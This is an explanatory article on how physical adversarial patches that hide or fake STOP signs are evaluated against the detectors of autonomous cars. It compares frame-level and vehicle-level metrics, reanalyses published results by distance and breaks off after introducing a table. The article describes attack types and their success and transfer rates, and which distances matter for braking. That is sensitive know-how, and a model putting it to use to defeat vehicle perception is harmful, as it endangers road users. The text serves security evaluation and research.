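# System-level and component-level evaluation of physical attacks on autonomous driving perception

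## Driving systems, physical attacks and the two levels of evaluation

An autonomous driving system is the set of sensors and programs that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle with little or no help from a person. Some of these systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, assist a driver who must keep watching the road, and others run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Most rely on cameras and on neural networks that detect cars, pedestrians and signs in the images. Since 2017, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a printed pattern on a road sign can make such a network miss the sign, even though any human driver would still read it. They have tested far less often whether the vehicle then behaves differently.

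The STOP sign has become the standard test case. It is flat, so it is easy to print, and there is little doubt about whether a car obeyed it.

### One STOP sign, from camera to brakes

Nearly all industry-grade driving systems were modular when Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed this research in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). Separate programs handled perception, localisation, prediction and planning, and each passed its results to the next.

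Suppose a car with such a system is driving at 30 mph towards a junction with a STOP sign on the right, and its camera takes 20 pictures a second. The car moves about 0.7 metres between pictures, so the camera takes roughly 75 pictures over the last 50 metres. The sign is a few pixels across in the earliest ones. As the car approaches, the sign grows, changes angle and moves towards the edge of the picture.

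Each camera frame goes to the detector, a neural network that finds and labels the objects in it. Many of these studies use a fast detector called YOLO v2. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that YOLO v2 divides the frame into a grid of 19 by 19 cells. The network proposes five boxes for every cell, which makes 1,805 candidate boxes per frame. It gives each box a position, a confidence that the box holds any object at all, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software then discards the boxes with low scores and removes duplicates. If the detector correctly recognises a stop sign, one box labelled "STOP sign" remains.

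The detector processes each frame independently. The tracker module links detections over time and keeps track of an object even if the detector misses it in some frames. If the detector finds a sign in ten consecutive frames and misses it in the next two, the tracker can still report a sign at the same place.

Localisation supplies the car's own position, and prediction estimates where other road users will go, which matters little for a sign. The planner combines all this with the traffic rules and computes a trajectory, in this case one that stops the car at the stop line. The controller turns the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. The vehicle slows as quickly as its brakes and tyres allow, so the next image shows the sign from a slightly different place than if the car had kept its speed. Engineers call this a closed loop because the vehicle's actions change what its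 sensors detect next.

Failing to detect a stop sign in one frame is therefore not enough by itself to make the vehicle miss the stop. The sign must disappear from the tracker's output as well as the detector's, and this must happen before the vehicle decides whether to brake.

End-to-end driving models remove most of these hand-offs by mapping raw sensor input directly to a trajectory or to control commands. Any internal parts they have exchange arrays of learned features instead of lists of labelled objects. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, describe a field that has been moving from modular designs towards end-to-end ones. Shen and colleagues' 2022 statement that end-to-end designs existed only for demonstration is therefore out of date.

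The change matters for testing because an end-to-end model may have no detector output to score. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) faced this problem early, in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*. They painted black lines on the road in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded steering angles, lane violations and collisions. Right turns were by far the riskiest, while driving straight ahead was fairly robust. Sahu and colleagues tested two newer end-to-end models in CARLA while degrading the camera images with blur, electromagnetic interference or digitally added ghost objects. They measured a driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence (running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8), and in the worst case it fell by 99%. None of their attacks was a printed patch, so the figure is not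 evidence about stickers on signs, but it does measure driving, unlike most of the older patch results.

### What the attacker puts on the sign

A physical adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed to cause an error in a neural network, that an attacker attaches to a real object. The idea grew out of digital attacks, in which researchers changed images too slightly for a person to notice. A roadside attacker can change only the scene in front of the camera, not its pixels, and faint changes rarely survive printing, distance and poor light. Patches are therefore large and visible. Eykholt and colleagues covered a whole stop sign with a poster or added a pair of stickers, and tried to make the changes pass for graffiti or odd lighting. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white lettering.

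*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the usual names for the two kinds of attack. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues call these disappearance and creation attacks. Hiding a STOP sign could make a car drive through a junction without stopping, and making a false one appear could make the car brake for no reason.

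Hiding is a demanding goal. If P(s, b) is the score for "STOP sign" in box b of grid cell s, and t is the score below which the software discards a box, a hiding attack succeeds in a frame only when

max P(s, b) < t, taken over all cells and boxes.

One surviving box is enough for a detection, so the pattern has to suppress every box. It has to do so again in the next frame, from a different distance and angle. Zhao and colleagues stress that success in one or a few frames of video is not enough.

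Some attacks fall between the two kinds. One of the ShapeShifter signs made the detector report a person where the STOP sign stood. The planner then receives no STOP sign, so the stop rule is not triggered, just as if the sign had been hidden. The car might still slow down for a person at the roadside, but a count of misread signs would not show this.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its structure and weights, and can calculate how each change to the pattern shifts the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the pattern on a substitute model and tries it on an unknown one. Two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues were white-box. An attack on a commercial car would probably depend on transfer, because the maker does not publish the detector.

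Some patches transfer to other detectors much better than others. Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster made for YOLO v2 on Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory and 40.2% outdoors. Zhao and colleagues report success of up to 72% outdoors on models they had not used to make the attack. Chen and colleagues' patterns transferred much less well. Six of the seven other models in their results still found a stop sign in all 15 test photographs of one pattern. Their "person" pattern did better, and one of the seven models found the sign in only one photograph of it. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) measures transfer systematically across detectors, datasets and classes of object, using printed posters and clothing. Given these differences, an attack's success rate against one detector is weak evidence of how well it will work against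 another.

### Two levels, and what lies between them

Component-level evaluation measures an attack only by its effect on the output of the model it targets. For a hiding attack, the usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of frames in which the detector gives the output the attacker wants. System-level evaluation measures what the whole vehicle does under attack. For a STOP sign, the natural metric is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the vehicle crosses the stop line.

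attack success rate = frames in which the sign goes undetected ÷ all frames tested

violation rate = runs in which the vehicle crosses the line ÷ all runs

Component-level evaluation measures attack success as a share of frames, and system-level evaluation measures it as a share of runs. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from reading the first as the second. In the 75 frames from the approach at 30 mph, for example, an attack success rate of 70% means that the detector still finds the sign in about 22. With the same success rate, the car has a very good chance of stopping if several of those 22 frames come early and in a row, but no chance if they all come in the last few metres.

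Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, set out what has to surround the attacked model before a test counts as system-level. There are three additions:

- The rest of the driving software. For a detector this means the tracker, the planner and the controller, running in a closed loop.
- The vehicle's physical limits, which control engineers put in a "plant model": how hard it can brake, how fast it can steer, where the camera sits. These fix the minimum braking distance, the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop from its current speed.
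- The driving scenario with its rule. The tester has to state the speed limit, the lane width, the position of the sign and what counts as failure, such as passing the stop line.

Omitting any of these can change the result even if the patch stays the same. The same run of missed frames may be harmless at 25 mph but dangerous at 50 mph, because the braking distance is longer at the higher speed.

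Shen and colleagues describe the problem as two "semantic gaps". The first is between what an attacker can physically do and the model's input. Stickers and lasers change the physical scene, while the theory of adversarial attacks deals with changes to pixel values, and an attack that works on pixels may have no physical counterpart that a printer can reproduce and a camera can pick up. The second gap is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour. Missing an object may not affect driving if the object is still too far away to matter for braking, or if the tracker keeps following it despite the missed detection.

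When researchers print a patch, film it from a moving car and run a detector on the video, they test much of what determines whether an attacker can physically influence the detector's input, but not whether the detector's errors change how the car drives. This omission is easy to overlook because video shot through a windscreen looks like a test of a car.

### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

The best-known early dispute in the field concerned both gaps, and the participants did not always distinguish between them. It began when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered STOP signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away, and ran YOLO on the photographs. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected the clean sign in 65% of photographs and the sign altered by one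 of their stronger methods in 29%. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%. They concluded that the attack stops working at a distance.

The results at 1.5 metres are less reassuring, because the detector already missed the clean sign 72% of the time, which left very little room for the attack to add more misses. This is why every attack result needs an unattacked baseline, the same test with a clean sign. Without one, a tester could have claimed 73% success for a pattern that had almost no effect.

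The team also drove a car with a windscreen camera towards larger printed signs, and the detector rarely misread them. In the worst case, it labelled one a sports ball for two frames. The team argued from this that a patch works only over a narrow range of distances, so a car that takes a rolling majority vote over recent frames will still identify the sign. This is a good, early argument about the system as a whole, but the experiment included neither a controller nor a vote. The team also conceded that its attack on the detector was not ideal, because much of the effort went into outputs unrelated to the sign.

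Evtimov and colleagues had meanwhile produced STOP signs that a neural network misread from many distances and angles. Their network was a classifier, which labels an image already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in a full street scene. In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Evtimov group's videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Their explanation was that a close crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. They added that nobody had yet shown evidence of a physical pattern that defeats a detector.

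The word "currently" in that title was justified. Later that year, three of the same four researchers made such patterns in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). The patterns required large, obvious changes to the sign. Of three printed versions, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, the most extreme, did better, but the researchers acknowledged that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

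Stronger results followed in 2018. Chen and colleagues put a real STOP sign and a patched one side by side in a parking lot and filmed them with a phone while driving towards them at 5 to 15 mph. In one video of 405 frames, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It detected the patched sign correctly in one frame, misclassified it as a person in 190, and detected nothing there in the other 214. Eykholt and colleagues made YOLO v2 miss the sign outdoors in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with stickers, at distances up to 30 feet. Zhao and colleagues then extended the range to 25 metres and to angles of up to 60 degrees either side, with outdoor success rates above 60% for YOLO v3 and 78% for Faster R-CNN.

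That refuted the claim that physical patches cannot defeat detectors. Shen and colleagues later cited the "no need to worry" paper as an early belief that the field had overturned, which seems right about detectors but premature about cars. Chen and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be shown" whether their style of attack works on safety-critical systems, and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles as an open question. When Wang and colleagues later connected the detector to a simulated car, none of the earlier attacks they tried caused a violation, even though the best had a success rate above 70%.

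*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection. An attacker who wants a car to miss a STOP sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one never did. Designers must therefore build cars that cope with a missing sign even if nobody uses patches. One reply is that people notice a bagged sign and fix it, while a patched sign that drivers can still read might stay up for months. The objection still provides a useful standard, since a patch is a new danger only to the extent that it does something a missing sign does not.

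### How often researchers tested the vehicle

The survey by Shen and colleagues gives the fullest count of component-level and system-level evaluations, though it is now dated. They collected 53 papers, mostly from the leading security, vision, machine-learning and robotics venues from 2017 to 2021, plus a few well-known papers from elsewhere. Several papers attack more than one component, so the survey counted 63 evaluations. Of these, 90.5% included a component-level test and 25.4%, or 16, included some kind of system-level test. For camera object detection, the most heavily studied component, the system-level share was 7.4%. Earlier surveys of neighbouring fields had found system-level tests in all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. Drones are also physical machines, so the difficulty of testing such machines cannot fully explain the low share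 in autonomous driving.

More recent papers suggest that the habit of testing only components has lasted, though none of them repeats the count. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that every existing paper on hiding objects from driving systems had tested attacks only at the component level. In 2026 Sahu and colleagues still described most earlier work as testing modules in isolation, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gave the lack of closed-loop tests on real hardware as a central reason for its own experiments. All three papers used this gap to justify their own work, so they may overstate it, and the share today may well be higher than 25.4%.

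### Why component tests are still worth running

Component tests are still reasonable, partly because they are cheap. Chen and colleagues needed a printer, a phone and an empty parking lot for theirs. By contrast, Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for a single autonomous test vehicle. Testing with a real vehicle also requires a test site and engineering time, and it is risky because the experiment is meant to make the car drive dangerously. Simulation costs much less, but researchers still have to modify the simulator before it can show an attack.

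Component-level evaluations are also easy to repeat. Lu and colleagues checked the claims of Evtimov's group within months by downloading its videos and running other detectors on them. Nobody can repeat a closed-loop road test this way, because a different detector would have made the car brake at a different moment, and the camera would have recorded a different video.

A component test also isolates the fault. If a car in a full-system test drives over the stop line, the detector may have missed the sign, the tracker may have dropped it too soon, or the planner may have handled it badly. Some driving software can also override its models' outputs, so a car that stops does not prove that the detector worked. Shen and colleagues raise the same difficulty for prediction and planning, whose weaknesses are hard to study unless researchers can separate them from errors in earlier components.

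Testers can use component-level results to decide which patches to test at the system level. If a modular car detects signs only through its camera, a patch that leaves detection unchanged at every distance cannot affect braking, so a tester can drop it without paying for a vehicle or a simulator. A patch that does cause misses justifies the more expensive system-level test. For that test, the tester needs the component-level detection rate at each distance, with and without the patch, since the average over all frames is nearly useless.

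## Defining the failure and measuring the detector at each distance

Before printing a patch, testers have to define what counts as a failure. "The car fails to stop" is too vague, because the car might stop half a metre late, stop in the middle of the junction, or never brake, and these are not equally dangerous.

### Choosing the outcome measure

Shen and colleagues' test platform, PASS, reports two numbers for a STOP sign besides the violation rate. The stopping rate is the share of runs in which the car stops anywhere, so a car that stops half a metre late counts as both a stop and a violation. The violation distance is how far past the line the car ends up. Shen and colleagues set it to infinity for a car that never brakes, which distinguishes that car from one that stops late.

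A car that crosses the line has broken a traffic rule, but it crashes only if another road user is in its path and it also fails to react to that road user. A patch on a sign does not hide a crossing lorry, so the car may still brake for it. The collision rate therefore depends heavily on the traffic the tester puts into the scene, and it is zero for every patch at an empty junction. The collision rate makes more sense as a measure when the hidden object is something the car can hit. Wang and colleagues used it for a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, and counted the runs in which the simulated car struck the pedestrian.

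Route completion, the share of a planned route that the car finishes, is common in simulator benchmarks but suits this attack badly, because a car that ignores every STOP sign still finishes its route and may finish early. Sahu and colleagues used a driving score that penalises a missed sign only mildly. Route completion and trip delay are better suited to attacks that stall a car or make it brake unnecessarily. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated an appearing attack of this kind by counting the trials in which a simulated car stopped for a STOP sign that did not exist.

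For a hidden STOP sign, the violation rate is the best main measure. Evaluations should also report the violation distance, because a rate of 100% could mean that every car stopped with only its bumper over the line.

### Conditions to fix beforehand

Speed alone can decide the result of a test. Shen and colleagues tested three attacks at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph. One of them, Chen and colleagues' ShapeShifter sign, made the simulated car drive past the stop line at 10 mph but not at any higher speed. Wang and colleagues tested at 25, 30 and 35 mph because they considered these the most common speeds on roads with STOP signs. A tester who picked the speed after seeing the results could report either success or failure.

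Evaluators also need to fix the light and weather conditions. Shen and colleagues tested at three times of day and in three kinds of weather, while Wang and colleagues filmed only on sunny days. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a false STOP sign fooled the detector in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The sign's position also matters, for geometric reasons discussed below.

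The tester should state the exact trained detector model and the score below which the software discards a box. Shen and colleagues kept the thresholds of the original attack papers, 0.3 for Faster R-CNN and 0.4 for YOLO v2 and v3. A higher threshold would make the detector more likely to miss any sign, patched or clean. The tester must also report whether the attacker had that same model while making the patch. Ma and colleagues ran an appearing attack from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues on digital images. It fooled YOLO v3, the model it was made for, in 98.6% of cases, but it fooled Faster R-CNN in 20.4% and the newer YOLO v11 in 3.0%.

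The tester also needs an unattacked baseline for both the car and the detector under the same conditions. When Wang and colleagues tested their own stronger attacks, they left out the speeds at which the car already ran an unattacked sign. The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance. Both groups used ten runs per configuration. Even with no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence.

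### Three ways to count missed frames

With the failure defined, the next job is to measure the detector. The attack success rate is the simplest measure, but it ignores order, and a run of misses is much more likely to make a car lose the sign than the same number of scattered ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed the best success rate over n consecutive frames. If m(i) is 1 when the detector misses the sign in frame i and 0 when it finds it, then

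best success over n frames = the largest value of [m(k) + … + m(k+n−1)] ÷ n, over all starting frames k.

They used n = 100. Shen and colleagues cut this to 50, because most of their simulated approaches ended within 100 frames.

The second measure is better, but it still does not record where the run of misses occurred. The same n also covers more road at higher speeds. At 20 frames per second, 50 frames last 2.5 seconds, in which a car covers about 34 metres at 30 mph and about 11 metres at 10 mph. In the simulations of Shen and colleagues, the ShapeShifter sign scored 97% or more on this measure in every configuration, yet the car stopped in every run above 10 mph, so the score is of little use for predicting whether the car will stop.

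To measure success by distance, the tester divides the approach into short ranges and computes a separate rate for each. The ranges should not overlap. Shen and colleagues report success within 10, 20 and 30 metres, and each range includes the one before it, so a strong effect close to the sign can hide a weak one further away. Wang and colleagues used separate ranges, so their results are easier to reanalyse.

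Researchers can also choose what counts as a miss. Many patch studies report mean average precision (mAP), a general score for detector quality that falls when boxes are badly placed as well as when objects go undetected. A box usually counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures in which a patch drives mAP almost to zero while the detector still draws boxes on every person. The boxes are too small, or there are several where there should be one, but a car would probably still brake for the people in them.

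Their alternative counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches that person at all. It also drops every image in which the detector found nobody before the patch went on. The rule is strict for each person but looser for each image, since one hidden person in a crowd makes the whole image a success. This difference disappears when the only target is a single STOP sign. However, a box in the right place with the wrong label does not trigger a stop, so a frame should count as a miss if no box labeled "STOP sign" touches the sign at all.

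### Filming a sign at the roadside

Wang and colleagues measured five combinations of attack and detector, using the most effective published attack for each of four detectors. The attacks were RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack), SIB (Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack) and FTE, the most recent of the three. The team printed each pattern on several large sheets, joined them into a full-size sign, and stood it beside a real road.

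They then filmed along the driving direction with a phone, from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They chose 45 metres because a car at slightly more than 50 mph needs about that distance to brake, and because earlier tests had all used shorter distances. At about 4 metres, the car's camera loses sight of the stop line. They split the approach into nine ranges, eight of 5 metres and the nearest of 1 metre, and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

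Earlier studies mostly moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign on its post to imitate other viewing angles. Wang and colleagues object that cars do not drive straight at STOP signs. If a sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and faces the traffic squarely, the camera sees it at an angle of arctan(3/D), where D is the distance along the road. That angle is about 4 degrees at 45 metres, 9 degrees at 20 metres, 17 degrees at 10 metres and 37 degrees at 4 metres. As the car approaches, the angle grows and the sign moves towards the edge of the image.

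Turning the sign lets the tester combine any angle with any distance while the sign stays near the middle of the picture, but many of those combinations never occur on the road. In this example, the camera would see the sign at 60 degrees only from 1.7 metres, when it is too late to stop at the line. Driving straight at an unturned sign has the opposite fault of producing a head-on view at 5 metres. Averages over such tests include frames that no car will record.

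One comparison suggests that the test setup can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. When Wang and colleagues first repeated the outdoor test of Eykholt and colleagues, which covers distances up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), their version of the RP2 patch succeeded in 61.0% of frames. In their roadside video, it succeeded in 41.8% of frames from 4 to 5 metres and 10.0% from 5 to 10 metres. The older test includes the last 4 metres, which the roadside video leaves out, so the viewing angle may not explain the whole difference.

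### What the detector could see without the patch

The table gives the share of frames in which two of the detectors found the sign in the roadside test.

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP2 sign | YOLO v5, clean sign | YOLO v5, FTE sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
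| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 71.2% for RP2 on YOLO v2, the highest of the five combinations. This figure is the unweighted mean of the miss rates at nine distance ranges. Five of the nine rates are 99.9% or 100%, but they are almost no use for measuring the patch's effect, because YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres either. The clean sign's mean miss rate over the same nine ranges is 66.4%, so the patch adds less than 5 percentage points.

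Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one, in 76.2% of frames against 71.3%, and then in 34.6% against 31.3% farther out. With 400 frames per rate, chance can easily produce gaps of this size, and the real uncertainty is larger still because neighbouring video frames look so alike. The result is best read as no measurable effect at these distances. The patch had a measurable effect only in the last 10 metres, which is very late for a car that still has to brake.

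A simple correction is to average only over the ranges where the detector can detect the clean sign. For YOLO v2 these are the nearest four, and the success rate over them is about 35%, half the published figure. That rate should be compared with a baseline of about 24%, the share of frames over the same four ranges in which YOLO v2 missed the clean sign. The next table applies the correction to all five combinations, keeping a range only if the detector found the clean sign in at least a quarter of frames. That cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a tester should choose it before looking at the attacked results.

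| Attack and detector | Patched sign missed, all nine ranges | Clean sign missed, all nine ranges | Ranges kept | Patched sign missed, kept ranges | Clean sign missed, kept ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4 | 35.3% | 24.4% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 5 | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 5 | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 8 | 33.6% | 16.8% |
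| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 9 | 5.2% | 0% |

The correction changes the ranking as well as the numbers, because the usual average includes failures the detector would have made without the patch. RP2 on YOLO v2 is the strongest attack by that average, but it adds the least of the five to the baseline over all nine ranges, slightly less than SIB on Faster R-CNN. FTE on YOLO v5 adds the most, although its usual average is the second lowest.

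Wang and colleagues knew that the overall average is too generous, and they also report an average over the distances that matter for braking. For RP2 this average is 33.1%, which equals the mean of the three ranges from 5 to 20 metres. YOLO v2 missed the clean sign in 32.5% of frames over those same ranges, so the patch accounts for almost none of the 33.1%.

Averages still hide where an attack works. For that, the tester can compute the share of detections that the patch removes in each range:

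share removed = 1 − (detection rate with patch ÷ detection rate without patch).

The share is undefined where the clean rate is zero, because there are no detections to remove. For FTE on YOLO v5, the share is zero between 5 and 15 metres, about 11% at 20–25 metres, 46% at 25–30 metres and 93% at 30–35 metres. Out to about 25 metres, the patch has roughly the same effect as moving the sign 5 metres further away. YOLO v5 detects the patched sign at 20–25 metres about as often as the clean one at 25–30 metres. This effect is real but far smaller than "hidden in 41% of frames" suggests.

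The far ranges carry so much weight in these averages because a car approaching at constant speed records most of its frames while the sign is still small in the picture, when detectors perform poorly on any sign. The sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so it only doubles between 45 and 22.5 metres, a stretch that covers more than half of the filmed approach.

### When the original attack cannot be rebuilt

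A weak result in a new test can mean a weak attack or a poor reproduction of a strong one. None of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues used came with source code, and the original researchers could not supply it when asked. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt RP2 and FTE, and for SIB they printed sign images that the original team had shared.

Shen and colleagues' check on RP2 is a good model. They first ran their copy of the attack in the original outdoor setup and got 61.0%, where Eykholt and colleagues had reported 63.5%. They then repeated the test in a simulator and got 66.4%. A poor result in a new setup can count against the attack only after a match like this. ShapeShifter was easier to check because its code is public. They ran the code in simulation at the paper's 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the attack succeeded at 12, compared with 11 in the paper.

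Shen and colleagues tried to rebuild SIB but could not match its published effectiveness. In their simulations, they instead dropped detections at the published rates, which range from 32% to 94% for distances of 5 to 25 metres on YOLO v3. Using the original team's images on YOLO v3, Wang and colleagues measured rates of 0% from 5 to 15 metres, 9.6% from 15 to 20 metres and 61.8% from 20 to 25 metres. If these lower rates are typical, the earlier simulations overstated the attack's effectiveness.

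On Faster R-CNN, SIB reached only 5.2%, all of it between 40 and 45 metres. Wang and colleagues call the result anomalous. They used a Faster R-CNN from a public toolbox, which may differ from the one the original team attacked, because two networks with the same design can have different weights. The 5.2% is therefore better evidence about transfer between two such networks than about SIB's strength against its intended target. It should not count as a failed white-box attack, and we can learn little from a system-level test that uses this patch about what a better-matched one would do.

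Papers in this field often don't release their code. Shen and colleagues found that only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences had released theirs, while more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences had. They think hardware explains some of this, since attacks on sensors often need custom devices that are hard to share. That explanation doesn't apply to a printed patch, because the pattern is a single image file.

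### Results on newer detectors

The detectors in the roadside test are old, and recent work covers distance unevenly. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a stop sign and detectors as recent as YOLO v11, but it attacks computer renderings and leaves printed objects to future work. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the average fall in mAP on digital images and illustrates its physical tests with photographs, without a success rate for each distance. It also tests plain patches as a control. On one dataset, the detectors' average mAP was 50.5% with a white patch, 54.2% with a grey one and 28.3% with the adversarial patch. Covering part of an object affects detection by itself, and testing a clean sign does not reveal this effect, so a sign with blank stickers makes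 a good second baseline.

Other recent tests place the camera close to the sign. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a stop-sign patch that, with the camera 5 metres away, hides the sign only when a traffic cone stands nearby. Its moving tests, which used coloured light instead of a cone, began at 15 metres. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed ShapeShifter sign from 50 metres, and its object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres. The vehicle's second network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances. Two distances are too few to show how long the sign stayed hidden from the detector.

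Baseline problems persist with newer models. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) reports switching to a larger version of its detector because the original often missed distant plates with no patch on them. A detector can also fail when the sign is too near. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports a 100% success rate at hiding signs from 7 metres. The starting distance had to be longer than in the paper's other tests because the detector had to find the clean sign first, and its training images mostly showed small, distant signs.

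Attack success can also rise with distance. In one test in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), an infrared display in front of a traffic sign had a low success rate at 5 metres and a higher one from 10 to 20 metres. The target was a classifier, but the result is another reason not to extrapolate from a single distance.

Ma and colleagues measured how often recent detectors report a false STOP sign, rather than miss a hidden one, at different distances. They filmed a 60-centimetre poster head-on in sunlight and reported success rates in 5-metre steps out to 30 metres. YOLO v11 detected the false sign in every frame within 10 metres, but in only 41% from 20 to 25 metres. DETR, a transformer-based detector, stayed at 96% or above throughout. YOLO v4 fell to 17% in the furthest range, and Ma and colleagues suspect that it is bad at detecting small objects. Its detection rate for a real STOP sign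 at the same distance would show whether they are right.

Ma and colleagues also tested the poster in a simulated drive and compared it with appearing attacks from earlier work. The car stopped for their poster in all ten trials and never for the older attacks. They attribute the difference mainly to range, since the detector recognised the older patterns only at short distance, when it was too late for the car to respond.

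## Finding the distances at which a missed sign matters

A detection comes too late when the car no longer has room to stop. The stopping distance depends on the car's speed, the delay before the brakes act and how hard it brakes. A tester can calculate this distance before running any simulation and use it to see which rows of a detector's distance table matter.

### How much road a stop takes

During the delay the car keeps its speed v, so a delay of t seconds costs v × t metres. With a constant deceleration a, the car then takes v ÷ a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v ÷ 2, so it covers v² ÷ 2a metres while braking. The total is

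stopping distance = v·t + v² ÷ (2a).

| Speed | Braking alone at 6.0 m/s² | Braking alone at 3.4 m/s² | Added by half a second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10 m | 18 m | 5.6 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15 m | 26 m | 6.7 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20 m | 36 m | 7.8 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it almost doubles between 25 and 35 mph. The distance the car travels during the delay grows only in proportion to speed.

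Both decelerations come from Wang and colleagues' simulated car. The lower one is also standard in American road design. The Texas Department of Transportation's *4.11.1 Stopping Sight Distance* recommends it because about 90% of drivers brake harder than that, and because it lets a driver keep control of the steering on a wet road.

Wang and colleagues treat 6.0 m/s² as the vehicle's maximum deceleration, which looks a little low. Their source, a page called *Acceleration Parameters* on a website about police radar, gives roughly that figure for a reasonably skilled driver, but a maximum of about 0.8 g, or 7.8 m/s², for most production cars. Braking at 0.8 g would stop a car from 30 mph in 11 metres instead of 15.

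Everyday braking is far gentler than any of these. *Characteristic Vehicular Deceleration for Known Hazards* (1999) measured routine stops for a hazard the driver expected and found that deceleration peaked at about 0.25 g. A stop from 30 mph that never exceeds 0.25 g takes at least 37 metres.

The delay before braking is harder to estimate. TxDOT allows human drivers 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 34 metres, more than it travels while braking. Software should react faster. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.3 seconds between sensor and brakes, or 4 metres at 30 mph. Assuming half a second leaves some extra time for the software to confirm a detection over several frames, but a tester with access to the system should measure the delay instead.

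The formula gives the distance to the stop line, while a detection table normally gives the distance from the camera to the sign. If the line is 2 metres before the sign and the bumper is 2 metres ahead of the camera, the car has to detect the sign 4 metres earlier than the formula's distance, which is almost one whole row of a table with 5-metre steps.

### The critical range

The critical range is the set of distances from the sign at which detecting or missing it can still change whether the vehicle stops in time.

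The near end of this range is the minimum braking distance plus the distance the car covers during the delay. If the car has not begun to brake by that point, it will cross the line even if the detector finds the sign in every remaining frame. Further misses then do not change the violation rate, but they can increase the violation distance. If the hidden object is a pedestrian, they can increase the impact speed.

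The far end of the range is the greatest distance at which the detector normally finds a clean sign, since beyond it the detector usually misses the sign even without a patch. Wang and colleagues set it at the distance where the detector finds the clean sign at a small but non-zero rate, which the tester chooses.

The next table shows how much critical range remains for three of the detectors in the roadside test, assuming braking at 6.0 m/s² after a half-second delay. The far end of the range is the greatest distance at which the detector still found the clean sign in at least a quarter of frames.

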